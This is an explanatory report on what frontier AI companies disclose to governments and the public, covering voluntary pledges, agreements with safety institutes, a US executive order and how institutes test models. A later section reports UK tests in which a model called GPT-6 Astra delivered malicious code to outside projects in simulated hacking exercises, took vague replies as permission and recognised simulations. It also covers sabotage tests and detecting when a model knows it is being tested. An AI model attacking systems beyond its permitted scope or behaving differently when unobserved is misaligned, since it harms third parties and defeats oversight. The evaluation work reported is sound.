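# What frontier AI companies owe governments and the public: sharing safety research and disclosing model capabilities and risks

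## What are these duties, and who owes them to whom?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. Frontier developers, the companies that train such models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have promised governments and the public that they will test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and share some of what they find. They have made these promises in public pledges and in agreements with government testing institutes. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of these promises into law, but most of what companies do to manage these risks remains voluntary.

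### Why outsiders have to ask

Anyone can question a model once it is on sale and publish what it gets wrong. But only the developer knows what data the model was trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how it did on internal tests, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out in *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Outsiders cannot repeat the work to find out, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

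Unreleased models are the harder case. Leading companies have models that are more capable than anything they sell, and they use them in-house, a practice known as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem that this creates for regulators. Whether a law covers a developer often depends on how much computing power went into a model, what the model can do and how the company uses it, but the regulator has no authority to demand these facts until it has shown that the law applies. A public release gives the regulator some evidence, which it lacks when a model stays inside the company.

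Much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, and this is a stronger reason for a duty to disclose than the developer's superior knowledge. Plenty of firms know things about their products that nobody asks them to publish. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI that produces intimate images of people without their consent, where the victims suffer the psychological and social harm. A developer that delays a release for further testing may also lose business to a less careful rival. Left to itself, it therefore has some reason to test and disclose less than the people exposed to the risk would choose. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, adds that developers, unlike their customers, can adjust the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

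Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Doing so protects their intellectual property, their competitive position and sometimes the security of the model. But it can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed training data, and an outsider cannot easily tell why a company is withholding information.

Developers also have limited knowledge of their own models. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular output, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even the company may miss a dangerous ability. An honest disclosure can therefore be wrong, which is a good reason to share research on how to test models as well as the test scores.

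### Pledges, agreements and laws

A public pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a promise that no law compels a company to make. The company owes it to the world at large, so in practice no particular party can enforce it. Under an agreement with a government institute, the company owes its duties to a specific party. Such an agreement often takes the form of a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement on cooperation that is usually not enforceable in court. Statutes are the newest source of duties. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all require frontier developers to make some disclosures. A large American company can easily be subject to a pledge, an agreement and several statutes at once.

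What a company discloses depends on the audience. The public can read whatever the company posts on its website. A government may receive more if it agrees to keep the material confidential. Companies also give access to selected outside experts, such as academics or specialist testing organisations, who may see a model before the public does but often cannot publish everything they learn.

What changes hands is of four kinds:

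- access to the model itself, so that the recipient can run its own tests;
- documents about the model and the company's safety practices;
- research findings, for example on a new way of testing models or of getting past their safeguards;
- incident reports, meaning accounts of cases in which developing or using AI has caused harm.

These duties differ in how much the recipient has to take on trust. An institute with access to a model can check a claim itself, within the limits of its time and skill, while one with only a document has to rely on the company's account of its own tests. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so the British government has also begun to look at near misses, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

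Most of the documents go by one of two names. One is the **safety framework**, a company's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A framework might, for instance, require stronger safeguards before the company releases a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

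A **system card** is the public report that a company issues with a model, covering its tests, capabilities and safeguards. In 2025, several companies tested their new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. A reader would expect the system card to report that test result and describe the safeguards.

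**Residual risk** is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous question but answer it when the user rephrases it in the past tense, a method that researchers have shown can work. The chance that someone gets real help this way is part of the residual risk. Outsiders need this figure most, because a highly dangerous capability with good safeguards may pose less risk than a moderately dangerous one with poor safeguards.

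### The institutes and their powers

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks, whatever its official name. Most safety institutes can request access to a company's model but have no power to require it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the first. The British government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to reflect a focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks and fraud, according to *UK AI Security Institute established* by the trade body ADS Group. The institute describes itself as a research organisation with a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and its research ranges from cyber misuse to whether people can keep control of AI systems that do not behave as intended.

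Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and depends on developers' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that "AISI is not a regulator". The committee warned that while companies cooperate only by choice, the institute cannot count on them to provide new models early, report incidents or act on a safety concern that they dispute. The government may change this. In October 2026 it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

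Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It is the government's main point of contact for the industry on testing, joint research and best practice. It emphasizes national security and also tracks how American AI compares with that of other countries.

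CAISI also works by agreement. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, by May 2026, when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI has gained this access without a legal power to require it, so the access lasts only as long as both sides want it to.

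The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a regulator. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, and developers that offer such models in the EU are legally accountable to it. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also owe the Office a model report, a fuller safety document than the public system card.

Canada and Japan modelled their institutes on the British one, according to the OECD, and Australia now has an institute of its own.

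### What the companies first promised

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced the first pledges, which were voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O’Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Three of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concern disclosure.

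Under the first, the companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The external testing involves "independent domain experts", and the companies did not promise to give any government a model to test. Under the second, they would "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get past safeguards. This is only a promise to try, and the concrete step behind it is to set up or join a forum. The sixth is the firmest, because the companies would publish a report on every significant new model they released, including its safety tests, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They could still leave out tests of dangerous capabilities, which they would report only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly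 disclose".

The administration's preface to the same document states the commitment more strongly. It describes a duty to test products before release and refers to "making the results of those assessments public", with no exception. Anyone who relies on the preface will think the companies promised more than they did.

The scope was also narrow. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. Read literally, this wording did not require a company to report on a new model that only matched its rivals' best. When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead compared each new model with the company's own most advanced one. Both texts were to stay in effect until regulations on substantially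 the same issues came into force, but neither makes clear whether a state or foreign law would count.

Government testing became part of the discussion at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that frontier developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems. On disclosure, they agreed only to "encourage" everyone concerned to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" on their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. A company could satisfy that by publishing its plans without its results.

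On the second day a smaller group, without China, discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies or company divisions, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's summary from the UK government, reports that they agreed that tests for harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed", and that governments had a growing role in making sure outsiders ran such tests. The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to companies. It was a real change from July, when governments had no part in testing. But the participants only acknowledged a principle, and no company committed to provide a particular model to a particular institute by a particular date.

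They also tied each government's role to models "developed within their countries". For the United States, that covers most Western frontier models. Britain launched its institute at the same meeting, but most leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, are more detailed. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, sets out eight numbered undertakings. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies would also name the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable,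 and continue developing or deploying a model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". By the time of a later edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies had joined and twelve had published a framework.

The seventh undertaking deals with disclosure. The companies promised public transparency about how they carried out the rest, unless the added risk or the loss of "sensitive commercial information" would be out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they could not publish, in more detail, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so CAISI has a clear claim on OpenAI or Anthropic under this clause. UK AISI has one only if the company regards it as a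 trusted actor, which the text does not define. Under the eighth undertaking, the companies would explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing their models, so a company that involved none of them could comply by saying so.

The Seoul text also covers an earlier stage of development than its predecessors. The signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", when outsiders have no model to test. They did not specify what they would tell anyone at that stage, and Belfield poses that question in the title of a 2025 paper, *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*

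## What do companies promise when they sign an agreement with a government institute?

An agreement with a government institute could specify which model a company will hand over, to whom and when, details that the public pledges left open. A few of the agreements companies have signed since 2024 specify some of these details. Most are vaguer than their announcements suggest, and every agreement whose full text is public includes a statement that it has no legal force.

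### Which texts the public can read

The British government publishes its general agreements with AI companies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes UK AISI, signed memoranda with three frontier developers in 2025: Anthropic in February (*Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, 2025), OpenAI in July (*Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, 2025), and Google DeepMind in December (*Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, 2025). All three are short, and safety takes up at most one section of each. The Australian Government (2026) has also published the memorandum it signed with Anthropic on 1 April.

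The public knows about the American agreements through press releases. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* covers the first two, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024 with the institute that is now CAISI. In May 2026, when CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST said that the institute had renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not list the changes, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether OpenAI and Anthropic now owe the institute more or less than they did in 2024.

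Two further agreements are public only through the signatories' descriptions. Google DeepMind signed a second memorandum in December 2025, this one with UK AISI, about research. Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025) describes it for the company, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* gives the institute's account. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's October 2025 agreement with Japan.

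| Agreement | Public source | Access to models | Research and information | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024, since renegotiated | NIST announcement | Major new models, before and after release | Joint research on testing and on reducing risks | Not announced |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | DSIT, full text | Not mentioned | Continued research on capabilities and security risks | None stated |
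| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | DSIT, full text | Not mentioned | Possible programme for sharing technical information | None stated |
| Japan's institute with Anthropic, October 2025 | Japan AI Safety Institute summary | Not mentioned | Exchange on evaluation methods | Not announced |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | DSIT, full text | "Priority technical access" | Information exchange and joint research | 36 months |
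| UK AISI with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Announcements by both sides | Shared for research, according to the company | Joint research and publications | Not announced |
| Australia with Anthropic, April 2026 | Australian Government, full text | Not mentioned | Technical exchanges | None stated |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | NIST announcement | Before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Targeted research and information-sharing | Not announced |

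### Access to models

Under the 2024 agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic were to give the US institute access to their "major new models" before and after public release. Access before release is more useful, because the company can still fix a problem or postpone the launch. NIST did not explain what makes a model major or how many days the institute would have with it before launch, though both matter a great deal. An institute that receives a model the evening before launch technically has access before release, but it can do very little with it.

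The 2026 agreements also cover testing before and after release, and NIST reported that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The version a company sells will refuse many dangerous requests, so testing it shows how well its safeguards work. To learn whether the model could plan a cyberattack, testers need a version that will attempt it. NIST reported only that developers often supply such versions, which is weaker evidence than a promise to do so every time.

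Evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's testing of a company's model. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

Of the three British memoranda, only Google DeepMind's mentions access to models, under which the company is to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The parties did not define "priority" or specify that access comes before release. Isaac and Larter write that Google DeepMind has worked with the institute to test its most capable models since November 2023, before the memorandum was signed. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic also refer to existing partnerships with UK AISI. The companies therefore probably hand over models under other arrangements. All three memoranda allow for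 these, because each is "without prejudice" to binding agreements.

### Findings, documents and joint research

An institute with access to a model still depends on the company to learn what the developers noticed during training or how they run their own tests. The agreements differ widely on how much of this the company will share.

OpenAI's British memorandum is the loosest. The company and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks, but the memorandum lists specific activities, such as a new programme for sharing technical information with UK AISI and joint safety research, only as things the collaboration "may include". OpenAI could do none of them and still comply. Anthropic's British memorandum is less detailed but makes a firmer commitment that the company and DSIT will continue the research on capabilities and security risks that they already do through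 the institute.

Google DeepMind agreed to a fuller exchange, covering the capabilities of frontier models and their effects in the real world, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress", economic effects and new security risks. The indicators are an unusual item because they concern the pace of development rather than the behaviour of any one model. The parties did not say which indicators they meant, but a company could, for example, tell the institute how much of its own research is now done by AI.

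The company's research memorandum with UK AISI has a definite agenda. Isaac and Larter list three subjects:

- ways of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before it answers;
- "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows instructions correctly but behaves in ways that are bad for people's wellbeing;
- the effect of AI on the economy, which the teams will study by simulating real tasks and having experts score them.

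Google DeepMind says it will share proprietary models, data and ideas for this work. The UK AI Security Institute mentions shared data and ideas but not models, and names only the first and third subjects as initial research areas. The two accounts are compatible and may differ only because of editing, but the text of the agreement would show what the company has agreed to share.

In the United States, the 2024 agreements provided for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The US institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, working closely with its British counterpart. Developers therefore have a practical reason to sign, since they get a second set of expert testers.

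Anthropic and the Japan AI Safety Institute agreed to exchange information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The agreement is about methods, so Anthropic could explain how it tests for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, without disclosing how its latest model scored.

Anthropic promised more when it announced its agreement with Australia than it did in the memorandum it signed. The memorandum provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutes, including Australia's own, to build a common understanding of new capabilities and risks. In the announcement, Anthropic said it would share its findings on capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It said this mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and credited "early access and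 technical information sharing" with helping governments there. Neither the Australian memorandum nor the Japanese summary mentions early access. Anthropic may well do everything it described, but an Australian official who wanted to hold it to joint evaluations would have to cite the announcement. Australia would also need an institute to run them, and its institute was still being established in late May, almost two months after Anthropic signed (Australian Government, 2026).

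None of the four published texts requires a company to hand over any specific document. A company could comply with all four without giving any government the results of its own dangerous-capability tests or a draft of its next system card.

### Confidentiality, publication and exit

The published texts contain little about confidentiality. DSIT and Google DeepMind agreed to follow data protection law and not to process personal data between them without a further agreement. These terms protect individuals but don't cover trade secrets or what testers learn about a model's weaknesses. Any rules on those must be in a separate document.

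The published texts also don't give an institute the right to publish what it finds, or a company the right to stop it. Google DeepMind's research memorandum provides for joint reports, which both sides presumably have to approve. Whatever the agreement says, an institute that wants early access to a company's next model has a reason to agree on wording with the company. An institute's own government can also prevent publication. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments.

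Google DeepMind's memorandum with DSIT lasts 36 months, until about December 2028. The other three published texts have no end date. None of the four includes a notice period, and one is hardly necessary because either side can stop cooperating at any time.

The British and Australian memoranda also cover business as well as safety. OpenAI and DSIT are to look for ways to use advanced models in government and may explore a role for the company in AI Growth Zones, part of the government's infrastructure plans. Google DeepMind is to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer. Anthropic "welcomes opportunities to engage" with the Australian Government on energy infrastructure. A minister who wants a company's investment has some reason not to press it hard about access to its models. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much this matters in practice.

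### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave companies another way to show the US government an unreleased model. The order is mostly about defending computer systems, and its part on frontier models has the same focus.

The process starts with classified benchmarks for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop them and set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a **covered frontier model**. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting White House advisers and other agencies. The Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, is only consulted in setting up this process. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers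 it significant that an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, leads the work, because the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria.

The designation is narrow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. Under the order, a developer also may not know whether its model is covered until the government tells it. Several laws instead set their threshold by the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret but argues that the government should publish the categories of capability that trigger a review. She points out that export-control rules have long combined public thresholds for encryption and hardware with classified methods of assessment.

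The order directs officials to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. A company can therefore ask before training is complete, but the order does not require it to. The Seoul commitments left unclear what companies would tell anyone at that stage.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for "up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is a maximum, so an offer of three days would be within the terms. The release to trusted partners may also come well before the public gets the model. The access is subject to protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and against insiders who might leak or steal the model. Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine these protections closely before opting in, because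 the details were still open when the order came out.

The company and the government then choose the **trusted partners** together. These organisations get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order's examples of such operators include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Early access to the most capable model on the market is also a commercial advantage, but the order contains no criteria for selecting partners. By early August about 100 organisations had access, according to De Mooy, and the government had not published how it chose them.

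Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by order without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt. Under a later clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a review could not sue based on the order's confidentiality language. It would have to rely on a separate agreement or another law.

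Officials had finished the framework by 3 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but it was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments, which may be the most important term for UK AISI.

The government had already shown in June how it might act. On 12 June the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for nineteen days, according to De Mooy. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said publicly that the government had asked it to do so. The wider launch came after the administration approved it in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing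 System* argues that a programme is voluntary only in name when companies can see what happened to a rival.

The think tank making that argument is strongly critical of the administration, and it concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the sequence of events supports a good part of the argument. The order let companies decline a review, but the government had other powers it could use against a model that worried it, and OpenAI agreed to a delay it had not planned. It is reasonable to infer that the export controls caused OpenAI to agree, but this is only an inference.

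### The laboratories' transparency agreements of 2026

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to US Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards. In the letter, which ARI (2026) published, they acknowledged that AI companies had "made progress on voluntary agreements to provide visibility into frontier development". They did not name the agreements or describe their terms.

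They may have meant an effort that OpenAI had announced the day before. OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body for the industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be modelled on the American self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers and investment firms. OpenAI's head of global affairs also said the companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026). The timing fits the letter, but no published terms connect the letter to the standards body, and the plans for that body are not yet an agreement to disclose anything.

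About two weeks later, after a meeting with President Trump at the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It came too late to be what the letter's writers had in mind. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes its four parts as layers of control, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the board. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies are to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) and give oversight staff enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems. Outside assessors are to evaluate the companies' controls, and an independent committee of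 the board is to review internal progress reports.

Most of the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI concerns how a company supervises itself. An outside audit could tell the public a lot, but only if people outside the company can read it, and by Duball's account the progress reports go to the company's own board. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the document as a path to self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The document appears to promise little more information-sharing with governments or the public than the Seoul commitments of 2024 did.

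### What follows if a company does not comply

Companies promise very little that is legally binding. Each British memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding", and the Australian one is a statement of intent without legal effect. None of them includes a penalty, a dispute procedure or a duty to explain why cooperation has stopped, so UK AISI had no remedy under the memoranda when some new models did not reach it. NIST's announcements mention no sanctions either. De Mooy notes that the US government has no statutory power to make companies hand over their models under the order, short of invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. The White House announced no means of enforcing the Joint Commitment, which President Trump called "morally binding".

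An institute can complain in public or end the collaboration. Complaining may embarrass the company but also puts future access at risk, and ending the collaboration deprives the institute of the models it wants to test. Governments can apply stronger pressure, for example through their spending on AI, but Britain has limited its use of spending for this purpose. Under its memorandum with Google DeepMind, taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. This prevents Google from winning favour by cooperating, but it also makes it awkward for the government to reward cooperation.

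The American government has relied more on pressure. In June 2026 the White House publicly urged Meta to submit its models for review, but Meta had not signed an agreement by the 24th, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). Such pressure can get a company to sign, but it has no clear connection to whether the company keeps its word. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to sign with the US institute. The Department of Commerce later restricted its models, but neither De Mooy nor the Center for American Progress identifies any term of the agreement that Anthropic had broken by then.

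## What do companies actually give the institutes for testing and research?

Companies mostly give the institutes a private connection to a model, often with its safeguards switched off and sometimes with its written reasoning visible. They share much less about how they trained it. UK AISI's technical reports are the best public guide to what companies provide, because the testers usually describe what access they had and how it limited their conclusions.

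### One evaluation, from scoping to publication

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) summarises tests the institute ran before OpenAI released the model publicly. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people build on. "Unsanctioned" means nobody had told the model to do it.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute built the test around recent cases in which models had attacked real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises, one of which was the institute's own. The test measured only whether Astra would break the rules of an exercise to finish it. It did not measure how well Astra could hack when told to, as a capability test would.

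OpenAI provided a connection that showed Astra's full chain of thought. The testers also ran the model without its cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In describing their method, they do not mention access to the model's internal workings or to documents about its training, and they do not say how many days they had.

Outside evaluators get anywhere from no time with a model before release to more than 20 working days, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that UK AISI and the testing firm Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Testers can run their existing tests in a few days, and with several weeks they can also design new ones for the model and repeat any that gave odd results.

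The testers prepared 100 scenarios for Astra, an OpenAI model. In each one, Astra had to solve a difficult exercise against a permitted target, usually starting from notes on earlier failed attempts. It also appeared to have an internet connection, but other language models, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the response to everything it did.

To elicit the behaviour, the testers set Astra to its maximum reasoning effort and ran each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns per run. When Astra noticed the simulator's mistakes, they let the simulator go back and correct them, since a model may behave differently if it realises a scenario is simulated. They looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had produced the most misbehaviour in early trials.

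In 29% of all runs, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the exercise. The figure was 6% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. The automated reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. After the testers added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, runs with attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49.

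These figures don't show how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Astra may also have realised it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 89% of a later set of runs, Astra wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. A model may attack more readily if it thinks there is nobody to hurt. The institute still considers the result concerning, because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

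The institute then released its summary and technical report on 28 September, and the technology site Notebookcheck quoted its findings in coverage of the model. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions, whether from misuse or from the model's own misbehaviour. It also described stricter isolation and monitoring of the model inside the company. It is unclear whether UK AISI's findings prompted any of these changes or whether OpenAI had already planned them.

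### What each kind of access shows

With ordinary access, testers use the same version of a model as paying customers, so they can find out what a member of the public could get from it. If they find a dangerous ability, the finding is solid, but if they find nothing, they have learned little. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that usage limits may stop testers from running enough trials for reliable statistics.

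CAISI often receives versions of models with safeguards reduced or removed, which give a much better estimate of the most a model can do. Testers can also compare such a version with the ordinary one to estimate how much protection the safeguards add.

Even this estimate can be too low. The AI Security Institute reported in mid-2026 that giving AI agents more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear. A test can also be too easy. GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the hardest simulated network the institute had built for hacking tests (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). Their results therefore show only a minimum level of hacking ability.

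The chain of thought helps testers understand why a model did or didn't do something. In the comparison by Järviniemi and colleagues, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever delivered malicious code to an outside project, so they had identical scores. But Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. A tester who read this could reasonably worry more about GPT-5.5 in a setting with fewer obstacles, a concern the scores alone would give no reason for. The chain of thought is still the model's own account of itself, and testers have no sure way to verify it.

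OpenAI has become more open about sharing its models' reasoning with UK AISI. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers tests of GPT-5 and three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. For the 2026 tests, the institute had the full reasoning of every model it analysed, including three from OpenAI.

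The same case study shows what testers do when they lack internal information. To test whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, they imitated a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that the company might use in-house. They worked out how the public tool operated by inspecting the requests it sent to Anthropic, and they used their own colleagues' sessions as examples of real use. In one comparison, they had to use the released Opus 4.5 because the pre-release version was not available.

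They found no sabotage by any of the four models. But a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, and both Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked. Records of how Anthropic's staff use its models would have made the scenarios more convincing. More generally, Charnock and colleagues argue that internal test results and details of the safeguards help outsiders find a company's blind spots and check its claims.

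Outside evaluators often don't get the deepest access, which would let them examine a model's internal calculations and retrain it for experiments. Companies have some reason for caution, since a tester with that much access could leak design secrets or the safeguards' weak points. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risk with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements and accounts that expire. They also suggest controlled connections that allow deeper tests without handing over the model. That seems right for a government institute, which already handles sensitive material, though company staff would still have to set up and supervise the access.

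### Findings that led to fixes

In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take control of systems the agent was using. In September, OpenAI said it had fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. UK AISI published a post the same month about its work with OpenAI and Anthropic to make their models more secure.

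This is how government testing ought to work, but the case was easy because the weaknesses were in the software around the model, which engineers can patch. The tendency that UK AISI found in Astra is harder to deal with because the company has to retrain the model or rely on filters and monitoring to catch the behavior.

The public rarely learns what happened to a particular finding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but that total does not show how many the companies fixed, or how quickly. NIST describes CAISI's agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to act on a finding. Fixing a vulnerability also does not make a model secure. By December 2025, the safeguards of every system UK AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

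### Joint research

Google DeepMind's research partnership with UK AISI covers wellbeing, the economy and models' reasoning, and builds on earlier joint work. Isaac and Larter give the example of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also worked on the paper.

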